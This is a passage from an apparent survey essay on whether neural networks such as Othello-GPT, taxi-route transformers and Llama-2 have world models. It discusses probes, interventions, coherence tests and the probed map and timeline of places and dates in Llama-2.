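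Neighbouring squares may have similar vectors simply because their contents tend to be similar, so the picture is only suggestive. Discs spread outwards from the centre and change colour in lines, so the states of neighbouring squares are correlated. Probes learn from these correlations too, and Li and colleagues themselves suggest that the shape may reflect them.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, separate the two explanations. An ordinary linear probe has 192 unrelated vectors, one for each combination of a square and a state. Their probe instead has one vector *r* for each square and one vector *f* for each of the three states, mine, yours and empty. It converts the network's activation into a matrix *B* and scores each combination as

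*r*ᵀ*Bf*.

All 64 squares share the same three state vectors, and each square has the same vector whatever its state.

With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, this probe was 99% accurate. It needed 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Compressing the linear probe to about the same size by a standard method reduced its accuracy to 85%. The 192 directions therefore share a good deal of structure, beyond being compressible.

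Lee and colleagues then compared the vectors of all 2,016 pairs of squares. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. As a control, they replaced the network's activations with artificial ones, built from real game boards using a random vector for each combination of square and state. The distance in rows and columns then explained 24% of the variation. In another control, with randomly coloured boards, it explained only 3%.

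The 24% confirms that correlations among squares can produce some of the board-like shape by themselves. The remaining difference is good evidence that the network's activations add to it. About 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board. Similarity was highest for nearby squares in the same row, column or diagonal, the lines along which players trap discs. The layout may therefore reflect which squares interact during play as much as how far apart they are.

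The probe also worked for interventions, with almost no errors after an edit. But Lee and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the network itself represents the board this way. Their edits change the state of a square, which shows that the state affects the network's behavior, but not whether the similarity between two squares' vectors does too.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) think that probes reveal too little about how information is arranged as a whole, so in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* they compared models' activations with each other. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral. When trained on the full set of synthetic games, every model produced illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. They then looked for a linear mapping that aligned two models' activations at the same points in the same games. The average similarity after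 alignment was between 69% and 97%, depending on the models and data.

These scores compare models with each other, not with a board. Renaming the squares wouldn't change the scores, so they can't establish a two-dimensional layout. Two models can also agree because they use the same shortcuts or make the same mistakes. The aligned models had learned from only 20,000 games each, and between 27% and 38% of their moves on synthetic games were illegal.

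It is also unclear what counts as a high score. If all of a model's activations share a large component, aligning that component could make two models look similar whatever else they represent. A comparison with untrained models would help, but the paper doesn't include one. Its abstract also reports up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", the task of matching a model's representations to positions on the board without labelled examples, but none of its tables shows this result.

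Yuan and Søgaard offer some direct evidence about layout. They illustrate one position for two models, and in both, the square whose representation was most similar to that of the top predicted move was next to that move on the board. For a square away from the edge, this would happen by chance about one time in eight. The result agrees with the geometry that Lee and colleagues measured, but two examples add little to their evidence.

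### What each view can conclude

Someone who judges world models by format and requires only a simple readout can accept Othello-GPT as a clear success. It satisfies the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg if the simplified description of the world is a board with squares labelled mine, yours or empty. The vector additions meet the definition's causal condition, and the large gap between the probe's accuracy and Garg's floor supports the claim that the network learned the board. Under the basic definition, even the one-layer network has a world model, although the network doesn't use it.

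The case for a world model is weaker if a world model must have the structure of a map. The square vectors are partly arranged like a board, but rows and columns explain just over half of the variation in their similarity. This arrangement also belongs to the directions that all of the network's activations share, while a single activation supplies only the state of each square. Whether the activation counts as a map depends on whether the later layers use this arrangement or only their own rules about which squares lie in line.

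Those who judge world models by content and use didn't need to change their verdict in 2023. The first interventions had already shown that information about the board guides the network's predictions. The new labels improved the description of what the network represents, whether that is a board or a summary of the moves. This view is close to the working definition in *MetaOthello*, which defines a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data. That definition doesn't mention format, but it also doesn't require the network to use the representation. The one-layer network would meet it and still fail the stricter test that Harding and others propose.

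The network's use of the board also varies over the course of a game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than it computes the complete board. Editing the board in these later positions still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The network seems to have other ways of finding legal moves late in the game while continuing to use the board.

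The Othello experiments don't yet settle whether the network meets the combined view's criterion, which is that it exploits a relation among its internal states. The interventions show that the network responds to combinations of squares in a line. But if the later weights alone determine which squares form a line, this relation fails Shea's condition that it exist independently of how later processing treats the states. The similarity between square vectors would meet this condition, but nobody has shown that the network exploits it.

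An experimenter could test this by training a new network with a penalty that keeps the directions for different squares unrelated. The activations have 512 dimensions, which is enough room for the probe's 192 directions. If the new network learned as quickly as the original and did equally well on openings missing from its training data, the board-like arrangement would probably be a by-product. If it learned more slowly or made more mistakes on those openings, the arrangement probably helps the network apply what it learns about one part of the board to another.

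## Whether a world model must be coherent and support planning

The interventions on Othello-GPT show that a board state guides its next prediction. Some researchers would apply the term "world model" only to a system with *global coherence*, meaning that all of its answers fit one consistent state of the domain, however it arrived at them. Others require the system to plan with its model, as Craik did when he wrote of trying out actions before acting. Either requirement would exclude some networks that pass the tests described so far.

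### A board assembled from local rules

Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* discusses a 2024 study in which student researchers investigated how Othello-GPT computes the board state. They applied linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" to the activations after each layer, which showed how the network's estimate for each square changed. They then traced some of the changes to single neurons. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one early neuron pushes the estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning belonging to the player who has just moved.

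The rule is right when the new disc traps B4 and C4 against a disc of the same colour on D4. But suppose Black plays A4 to trap a white disc on A5 against a black one on A6, while row 4 has white discs from B4 to E4 and F4 is empty. Nothing in row 4 changes colour, yet the rule still pushes three white discs towards black. Other neurons have to outweigh it, and the network takes more layers to reach the correct state. The rule also applies only to these squares, so the same pattern one row down needs another rule.

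The students found a similar patchwork of rules in how the network chooses moves. They counted a neuron as on when its activation passed a threshold, and checked which features of 60,000 boards matched the times it was on. Many neurons responded to any of a few lines of discs that each make the same move legal. When the students switched off such neurons in the middle layers, the probability of that move fell by only about 1.5% on average, so no single rule matters much. They conjectured that the network adds up many rules of this kind instead of following one short procedure, though they couldn't rule out that it also does the latter.

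Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles. According to Mitchell, a world model should guide behaviour, be abstract and be efficient to use. Othello-GPT's representation of the board guides its behaviour, but rules tied to particular squares would help little on a 10-by-10 board.

However, any good solution in this kind of network may look like a set of local rules. A person can replay a game of 60 moves in order, but a network with eight layers can't update the board once per move, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. Even a simple computer program for finding legal moves runs hundreds of local checks. Someone who saw only the checks, and not the short loop that generates them, might call that program a bag of rules too. It seems more important that the rules together give the same answers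 whenever the board is the same, and researchers can test this without looking at any neurons.

### Two histories, one state

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents one way to test this in domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street grids.

They first show why it isn't enough to check whether a network's next move is legal. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, but it can make an illegal move only when some column is full. Each column can contain anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of states, and the program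 gets a nearly perfect score on the usual measure.

A smaller version, with two columns that hold three discs each, shows what a better test involves. Write a game as the list of columns that the players chose:

- "1 2" and "2 1" both lead to a board with one disc in each column.
- "1 1" leads to a board with two discs in the first column and none in the second.

*Compression* means treating histories that lead to the same state alike. For example, "1 2" and "2 1" allow the same continuations, so a network fails if it accepts "1 1" after only one of them.

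*Distinction* means telling different states apart. After "1 2" the first column has room for two more discs, and after "1 1" it has room for only one. Both columns are still open in both cases, so no single next move can distinguish the two boards. The continuation 11 can, because it is legal after the first history and illegal after the second. Six minimal continuations separate the boards in this way: 11, 121, 211, 1221, 2121 and 2211. *Recall* is the share of them that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second, so a network that gets three right scores 0.5. The program that treats all columns alike accepts all six after both histories and scores 0. *Precision* is the share of the network's distinctions that are real.

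John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that if the description of a domain has no redundant states, then for any two states, some continuation is accepted from one but not the other. Networks give every continuation some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a step as accepted if its probability is above 1%.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on taxi routes. Their street plan of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

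All three seemed to know the city. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid. The first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could also read the taxi's current intersection from the last layer. The coherence tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
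|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

For the last column, the experimenters replaced the network's turn with a random legal one at 10% of steps, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Even a 1% chance of a detour at each step reduced the share of the first network's routes that were valid from 99% to 69%. The network trained on random walks was much more robust, with 74% of its routes still valid when three-quarters of its turns were replaced.

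The compression scores need careful interpretation because the test is very strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one history, and the network failed if it rejected a single step of any of them after the other history. If each continuation had 30 turns and the network treated 99.9% of turns the same after both histories, with independent errors, it would pass only 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 41%, of the time.

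The threshold for accepting a turn also affects the scores. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1% to 0.01%, the network trained on random walks scored 79% on compression and still 97% on recall. This network may therefore be much closer to a coherent street plan than a score of 50% suggests. The other two networks scored poorly at both thresholds. Some of their low recall is unsurprising, since training on efficient routes should lead a network to assign legal but roundabout turns a low probability. But that doesn't explain their low compression scores, because the shortest way from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

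The researchers also drew the street map implied by each network's routes. They started with the real intersections and added real streets wherever they could. When a route contained an impossible turn, they added whichever false street would let the route continue longest. For the network trained on random walks, the map included streets that were labelled northwest but ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. The researchers also drew a map from valid routes with random errors inserted at the same rate, and it was much closer to the real one. Occasional random errors therefore don't explain the network's map. However, the map was drawn from the network's outputs, so it doesn't show that anything inside the network is laid out the same way.

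The same tests gave opposite results for two Othello networks. The one trained on championship games scored 0% on compression and 27% on recall, and with 10% random detours only 5% of its games remained valid. The one trained on random legal games scored 98% and 100%, and detours hardly affected it. The network in which the students had found a patchwork of local rules was also trained on random legal games. A network can therefore contain local rules and still behave almost perfectly coherently, so finding such rules is not by itself evidence that it lacks a coherent model.

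### Learning a new task from a few examples

A network could behave coherently on its original task and still make little use of the underlying state when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this with an *inductive bias probe*. The probe gives the network a small amount of new training and examines how the network generalises. Despite its name, it doesn't read activations.

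For a board game, the experimenters might label every board 0 or 1 at random, retrain the network on a few labelled games, and test it on games it hasn't been trained on. The network should give two histories the same label if they lead to the same board, and often different labels if they lead to different boards. The experimenters repeat this with many random labellings, since any single one could give a misleading result.

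On Othello, the networks generalised according to which moves were legal rather than the whole board, so they tended to treat different boards alike when the legal moves were the same. Linear probes, by contrast, can read nearly every square. Vafa and colleagues argue that many descriptions of the state may be readable from a network's activations, and that an ordinary probe can't show which one the network relies on. Their test also has the advantage of giving the same result whether a researcher describes discs as black and white or as mine and yours, because it depends only on whether two boards are the same.

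Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then retrained it to output the gravitational force on a planet. The forces it predicted were inaccurate, and the formula that best fitted them did not resemble Newton's law. The best-fitting formula also changed with the sample of solar systems.

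*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational forces failed to emerge in this experiment even after training on 20 billion tokens, for reasons that remained unclear. It distinguishes describing what happens next, as Kepler's ellipses do, from explaining why, as Newton's laws do. Kepler's laws describe how planets move compactly and consistently, without referring to force. A network that had learned them could therefore fail the test for Newton's law and still have a world model of the orbits. The changing formulas are more worrying than the absence of Newton's law, since they suggest that the network has no single account of forces. But the network produced these formulas only after retraining, so they may partly reflect how it learned the new task.

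### What a perfect lookup table shows

Behavioural tests could also be too easy to pass. Li and colleagues reject the assumption that a system with perfect accuracy must have a world model. Their counterexample is the noughts and crosses program with a complete lookup table. They name the work on taxi routes as an example of the approach they don't follow.

This program would score perfectly on both coherence tests. Sequences that lead to the same board have table entries containing that board and so allow the same continuations, while sequences that lead to different boards have different entries. The program would also handle detours, because a complete table includes every legal sequence. If the table is not a model of the game, perfect coherence isn't sufficient for having a model.

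Li and colleagues give a second reason for looking inside a system. Debates about world models are mostly about how systems work, and often about whether a system that performs well on a test will also perform well on inputs unlike those in the test. A complete table for noughts and crosses covers every position, but most domains are too large for one. A system that passes a million tests on taxi routes might still have gaps that the tests missed, and knowing its mechanism would help researchers predict where those gaps are.

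The 2025 test would sometimes detect a program that uses a table. Suppose someone teaches the program that the board reached by one sequence has the label 1. If the program adds the label only to that sequence's entry, it won't apply the label to other sequences that lead to the same board. A program with one record for each board would need to learn the label only once. This test is therefore closer than the earlier ones to what people seem to want when they say that a table isn't a model, although its result depends on both how the program learns and what it stores.

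### What incoherence counts against

Those who judge a world model by content and use have good reason to treat a few inconsistencies as flaws in the model rather than evidence that there is no model. A street map with some false streets is still a map of Manhattan, and the streets are false only because the map represents Manhattan. Harding's conditions even require that a representation be capable of error. On this view, the network trained on random walks has a fairly good but flawed model of the streets.

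But if inconsistencies are common enough, it becomes unclear whether the supposed content plays any role. For the network trained on shortest routes, the probe identified the taxi's location in 91% of cases. Yet in about nine states out of ten, that network accepted different turns depending on how the taxi had got there. It may not base its turns on the location that the probe reads, or it may combine the location with a lot of irrelevant information about the route. To help separate these possibilities, an experimenter could change the location encoded in the activations and check whether all of the later turns suit the new intersection. If they don't, the network fails the use condition, however accurate the probe is.

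Incoherence can also be evidence about format. If a network looked up its current intersection in a single stored street plan before each turn, two routes to the same intersection would lead it to the same entry, and it would accept the same turns after both, even if the entry were wrong. Mistakes that depend on the route are therefore evidence against such a lookup, much as inconsistent distances are evidence that a system doesn't calculate them from coordinates. The network might still have a street plan that other cues sometimes override.

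Li and colleagues think that many networks may be mixtures of this kind. Mitchell suspects that people also combine abstract models with rules of thumb, and that they lean towards the abstract models because their memory and energy are limited. A large network can learn far more special-case rules than a person can.

Requiring perfect coherence would exclude too much, probably including most people's knowledge of their own cities. A more reasonable requirement is that we can predict the system's behaviour on new sequences by assuming it has one consistent state. The Othello network trained on random games easily meets this requirement. The taxi network trained on shortest routes doesn't, because assuming it has a street plan would lead us to expect, incorrectly, that it can recover from a wrong turn.

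The same issue arose when Vafa and colleagues gave several language models logic puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it responded to further clues the same way in only 21% of cases. So GPT-4 could apparently solve the puzzles without keeping a consistent record of which arrangements were still possible.

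### Maps, orreries and simulators

Coherence concerns how well a system's answers fit together. Someone could also ask what kinds of answers its model makes possible. Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*, grades models of the solar system in this way:

- A *map* can show how much further from the Sun Saturn is than Mercury, even though nobody wrote that answer down. It can't show where the planets will be in three weeks.
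- An *orrery* can show when the next eclipse will come, once someone has set it to the right date and turned the crank. It can't show what would happen if Mars had never existed, because the orbits are built into its gears.
- A *simulator* that calculates the forces between the planets can answer that too, at the cost of more computation and a more complicated set-up.

*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* points out that all three are tools that need a user, and that it is unclear what the user would be inside a network. Andreas therefore includes the work left to the user when comparing models, so a system that needs an elaborate procedure to extract each answer has a poorer model than one that gives the same answer at once.

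This scale measures use more finely than a test of whether a state affects the next output. The mood neuron affects the next output but can be used to answer hardly any questions. Othello-GPT's board representation ranks well above the neuron because a researcher with the right probe can use it to answer questions about every square, and the network uses it to find legal moves on boards that no legal game could produce.

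It is harder to say whether the Othello network's representation of the board is also an orrery. Mitchell suggests that language models which track who is doing what in a story are like orreries, because they follow changes over time. But following changes that the input reports is different from working out changes in advance. Andreas describes experiments on a small language model that read instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. A linear probe recovered a beaker's full contents about 75% of the time, compared with 63% for assuming that nothing ever changed. Andreas allows that the model may have achieved some of this by noting which words, such as "empty", had been applied to each beaker. Even perfect accuracy would not show that the model can work out changes in advance, because the instructions supply each change.

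To plan, a system has to run its world model forward without new input, representing states that haven't occurred, comparing them, and acting on the comparison. The interventions on Othello-GPT don't show that it does this. We wouldn't expect them to, because each move in its training games was chosen at random from the legal moves, so looking further ahead wouldn't have improved its predictions. If Othello-GPT doesn't plan, that is therefore only weak evidence about what transformers can learn.

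Li and colleagues count a representation of the current state as a world model, without requiring simulation. That seems reasonable for interpretability, where finding such a representation is already informative. If simulation were required, the cognitive map in a rat's brain would also be a world model only when the rat planned with it. Researchers who build systems to choose actions have good reason to require simulation. They and interpretability researchers could avoid some disagreements by stating which questions can be answered using a model, and with how much further work.

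In 2024 Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries when they generate ordinary text, and higher only when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. Models that write out their reasoning can keep a simulated state in the text. The simulator would then be the whole system, including the text it has written, and a probe of a single activation might find only a small part of it.

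More powerful models also need more coherence. Andreas discusses an edit to a language model's activations that makes it treat Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple, without changing what it represents about Google. Andreas compares this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it elsewhere, and argues that even a map should have no internal contradictions. The unchanged information about Google does little harm if the model only has to answer who runs Apple, but a simulation of what the two companies do next would start from a state in which one person may be running both.

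### Structure, efficiency and explanation

Other definitions include several of these requirements. Mitchell quotes one by Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, in which a world model preserves the structure of real entities, relations and processes, guides behaviour, and has an "algorithmically efficient" form. The first two conditions are close to the view that structure counts only when a system uses it. The third would rule out the lookup table, since a table with about 100 copies of each board is an inefficient way to store a simple game.

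Efficiency is less decisive for Othello-GPT. It isn't obvious that one rule that works anywhere on the board would take fewer neurons than hundreds of rules tied to particular squares, because a transformer would still have to apply the general rule at every square within a few layers. An algorithm's efficiency depends on the machine that runs it, so a person's idea of a simple algorithm is a poor standard for judging a network.

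Yildirim and Paul also distinguish instrumental knowledge, which serves particular tasks, from worldly knowledge, which rests on a structured model of the world. The network trained on shortest taxi routes illustrates the difference. It was excellent at that task, but a few detours showed that its skill didn't extend much further.

In *Beyond World Models* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi doubt that even a good model of states and transitions would amount to understanding. According to Wu's *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), they ask whether such a model captures the insights that explain what happens. For example, a student can check that every step of a proof follows from the one before without grasping why the theorem is true. A system that tracked each step and the steps allowed after it would be in the same position. This is a good reason to distinguish having a world model from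 understanding. But it doesn't justify withholding the term "world model" from a system that tracks states correctly, because people can disagree about what understanding requires and still agree about what the system tracks.

### Using a map and making one

Wu's own argument limits what any amount of successful use can show. Imagine six places joined by paths. Two systems store the same correct table of which places are directly connected, and search it with the same procedure. They can say whether two places are directly connected, whether one can be reached from the other, and which route between them is shortest. Six places form 15 pairs, so there are 45 such questions in total, and both systems answer all of them correctly.

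Now both systems receive reports about a different set of paths between six places. The reports list whether a path exists for each of the 15 pairs, which is enough to identify one of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible maps. The first system writes the reports into a new table. The second keeps its old table and continues to answer questions about the old paths. Neither the 45 answers nor harder questions about the old map could have revealed this difference.

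The argument doesn't show that the second system lacks a model. Wu grants that its table has content, affects its answers and supports new inferences, including ones about routes that nobody had considered when the map was made. Someone who knows the search procedure can also justifiably trust untested answers, because it can be proved to always find a shortest route when the table is correct. This supports Li and colleagues' case for looking inside a system, because no finite list of correct answers could give the same assurance in a larger domain.

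Wu separates other abilities in a similar way. A system might install any new map that someone describes to it in full, but be unable to work one out from observations. It might learn from observations that someone else selects, but choose useless ones when left to explore. It might make a good map, but lose it when its memory is cleared. None of these failures would show that the system couldn't use a map while it had one.

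One could object that Wu designed one of the systems to fail. Wu replies that one such system is enough to refute the claim that using a map *entails* being able to make one, and doesn't claim that real networks resemble it. A network can learn a new rule from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, so fixed weights alone don't show that it can only use old maps. Researchers need evidence about learning to determine whether a particular network can also make new ones.

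Wu accepts that the interventions on Othello-GPT establish a representation of the board that helps predict moves. They don't establish that the trained network could learn another game from examples. Mitchell's complaint about the 10-by-10 board therefore concerns what the network could learn or adapt to, and a network could lack that ability while having an excellent model of ordinary Othello.

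The experiment on planetary forces is a less clear case. The planets obey the same laws before and after the retraining, so in one sense the network is only being asked a new question about a system it was already trained on. But it has to learn the new task from examples. A network with a good internal model of the orbits might learn badly from those examples and get the forces wrong even though its model is good. Experimenters could test this by building a network that demonstrably calculates orbits from Newton's law, giving it the same retraining, and checking whether it gets the forces right.

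## What the studies of space and time in language models show

The Othello and taxi networks learned from sequences that followed the rules of one small domain, but general language models learn from text on many subjects, so it is less obvious that they would need a map. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used probes to extract a literal map of the world and a timeline of history from Llama-2, and the probes worked well. Researchers have since argued about how much of the map's geometry comes from the model, and whether the model uses the map.

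### Coordinates and dates from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark used three already trained Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They gave each model names such as "Caspian Sea", "Fenway Park" and "Cleopatra", and recorded the activation at the last token of each name in every layer. They then fitted linear probes to these activations to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or a date, such as the year a historical figure died.

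If *A* is the table of activations, with one row for each name, and *Y* contains the true coordinates or dates, the probe's weights *W* are those that minimise

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖².

The first part is the probe's squared error. The second part penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise memorise much of its training data.

The researchers scored the probes on names left out of the fitting, using

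*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. These are the scores at 60% of the way through each model:

| Dataset | Names | 7B, linear | 13B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
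| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The probes' scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for a place's location before giving its name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better than linear ones, so the doubt about the first Othello probes does not apply to these results.

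### Leaving out whole countries

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise the serious possibility that the model has only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could then give the France feature a weight of 46 and the Kenya feature a weight of 0, roughly the two countries' latitudes. It would place every town near the middle of its country and score well. But the model would represent only which country each town is in, and the countries' locations would have come from the probe's training labels.

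To test this, they fitted probes without any places from one country, then tried them on that country. They measured the result by *proximity error*, the share of the probe's predictions that are closer to a place's true location than its prediction for that place. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing. For New York City, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433 when a borough was missing, which is not much better than chance. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, but that test is easier because a missing century usually lies between two that the probe has been fitted on.

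In plots, the probe placed countries it had not been fitted on in roughly the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents where countries lie relative to one another, and that the probe memorises how to convert this layout into degrees of latitude and longitude. They concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could also explain the result. For example, if the model had features for East Africa or the tropics, a probe not fitted on Kenya could still place Kenyan towns roughly.

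### Neurons for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found some whose activations track location or date fairly well by themselves. This is good evidence that the direction did not come from training the probe, since nobody trained these neurons to predict coordinates or dates.

The researchers then intervened on a few neurons in the 7B model. One neuron's activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They prompted the model with text saying that a famous work "was written in 19" and fixed this neuron's activation at a range of values. In all three examples, this alone could change the digit the model predicted next, and so the decade.

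They instead set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. With one space neuron at zero, the model was much less likely to complete a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe". The loss rose by 1.97, so the probability fell to about a seventh if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual. For the other space neuron, most of these passages were about climate, including one that gave the code for a town's type of tropical climate. That neuron may respond to climate, which varies with latitude, rather than to location itself. Nobody fixed a space neuron at different values to see whether the model would place a town somewhere else.

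The first version's abstract concludes that language models learn "literal world models", which it explains as coherent models of the process that generated the data. The 2024 version, quoted by Barenholtz (2026) in *World Properties without World Models*, claims only "the basic ingredients of a world model". This is more cautious about structure, since ingredients needn't fit together into a model of any process, but not about content, since that version also describes "grounded representations that reflect the real world".

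### What a linear fit says about format

A good linear fit shows that activation space has one direction along which places are ordered from south to north and another along which they are ordered from west to east. These orderings are properties of thousands of activations taken together, which form a structural space in Facchin's sense.

The fit doesn't show that the model can calculate a distance. To do that from latitudes φ and longitudes λ, the model would have to bring two places together and compute something equivalent to

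*d* = 2*r* arcsin √(sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2)),

where *r* is the radius of the Earth. Subtracting the coordinates is not enough. Ten degrees of longitude is about 1,110 kilometres at the equator but only about 555 at the latitude of Oslo. Routes would require still more, since coordinates don't say which places a road connects, and a readable location didn't save the taxi network from failing after a few detours.

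Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model represents each place as a mixture of the nearest points in a mesh of reference points at several levels of detail, rather than as a pair of coordinates. A town might be partly "near Lyon" and partly "in eastern France". The probe would then convert the mixture into latitude and longitude. If they are right, finding the reference points would be better evidence about the format than fitting more accurate coordinates.

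### Cities in the Atlantic

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the measurements but rejected the conclusion. Texts that mention Dallas often mention Austin too, so a system that tracks what people write about cities will pick up something about where those cities are. Marcus wrote that this is "no substitute for a map". He also pointed out that the published map puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean, which no competent person would do.

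The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, proposed using these errors to test whether the model uses the positions that the probe reads. The tester would ask the model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the ocean and one that it places correctly. Davis expected the model not to answer as though the first city were in the ocean, which would show that it isn't using the position that the probe reads. This is a good test because the wrong position and the right one give different distances. If the probe placed both cities correctly, a memorised distance would look the same as a calculated one.

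However, the probe may cause some of the errors. London, England, is at about 51.5° north and 0.1° west, and London, Ontario, is at about 43.0° north and 81.2° west. If a model gave equal weight to both, a linear probe would tend to report the average, 47.2° north and 40.7° west, which is in the Atlantic. The probe would then place London in the sea even though the model was only undecided between two sensible locations.

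Davis also objected that longitude in this map runs from −180 to 180 degrees without the two ends meeting. Two places on the equator at 179° east and 179° west are about 220 kilometres apart, but the probe's scale puts them at opposite ends. As with black and white in Othello, this break comes from the labels. A network that stored a perfect globe, with three coordinates for each point on its surface, would do badly on this test because longitude is not a weighted sum of those coordinates.

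### How word counts produce a map

Marcus was right that the finding had precedents. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2009 study by Louwerse and Zwaan that recovered the rough locations of cities from how words occur together in text, and a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh that did something similar for Tolkien's Middle-earth. They object that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known places and found fairly weak correlations. But they did not run the older methods on their own, much larger datasets.

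Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why a linear probe can recover coordinates from counts of which words appear near each other. They study word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Their main assumption is that how strongly two place names are associated in text depends only on the distance between the places.

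A small example shows how this works. Three towns, A, B and C, lie at equal intervals along a road. Let the association between two names be 1 for a name with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.25 for A and C. With enough dimensions, the embedding method gives the names vectors whose dot products match these numbers. The squared distance between two vectors is then 1 + 1 minus twice their association, which gives:

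- 1 for A and B;
- 1 for B and C;
- 1.5 for A and C.

The vectors form a triangle whose longest side runs from A to C, and B lies level with the middle of that side. A probe that measures position along this side will put the three towns in the right order at equal intervals, even though no step in the method used the towns' locations.

Karkada and colleagues show that when there are many places, the vectors' main components are waves across the map, starting with the broadest. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight scale, which is why a linear probe can recover latitude or a date. The squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/*r* for dates and 1/√*r* for places, where *r* is the number of components. They found similar broad patterns for the 48 contiguous US states in word embeddings and in a language model's activations.

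The geometry doesn't depend on a few revealing sentences. The embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order even without any counts of two months occurring together. Words such as "ski" and "beach", which occur more in some seasons than in others, were enough to recover the circle. Geography probably works the same way, because languages, foods and institutions vary with place.

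This bears on whether Llama-2's map counts as learned by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which excludes whatever an equally simple function could read from the data. Word embeddings are themselves learned from a large body of text, so they can't show that nothing was learned, only that counting which words occur together is enough to learn it. How much Llama-2 adds to that is an open question.

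### The same places with fixed word vectors

Barenholtz measured this on Gurnee and Tegmark's released datasets of places and historical figures, using the same training and test split and the same kind of probe. In the simplest version, each name's vector is the average of the fixed vectors of its words, so no network processes the name and word order makes no difference.

Such averages can't separate London in England from London in Ontario. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a vector for each Wikipedia article, based on the words around links to that article and on the articles it is linked with. For comparison, Barenholtz extracted activations from Llama-2-7B and from Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model. For the names that have an article vector, the results were:

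| Representation | *R*², latitude / longitude | Median error | *R*², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of word vectors | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
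| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

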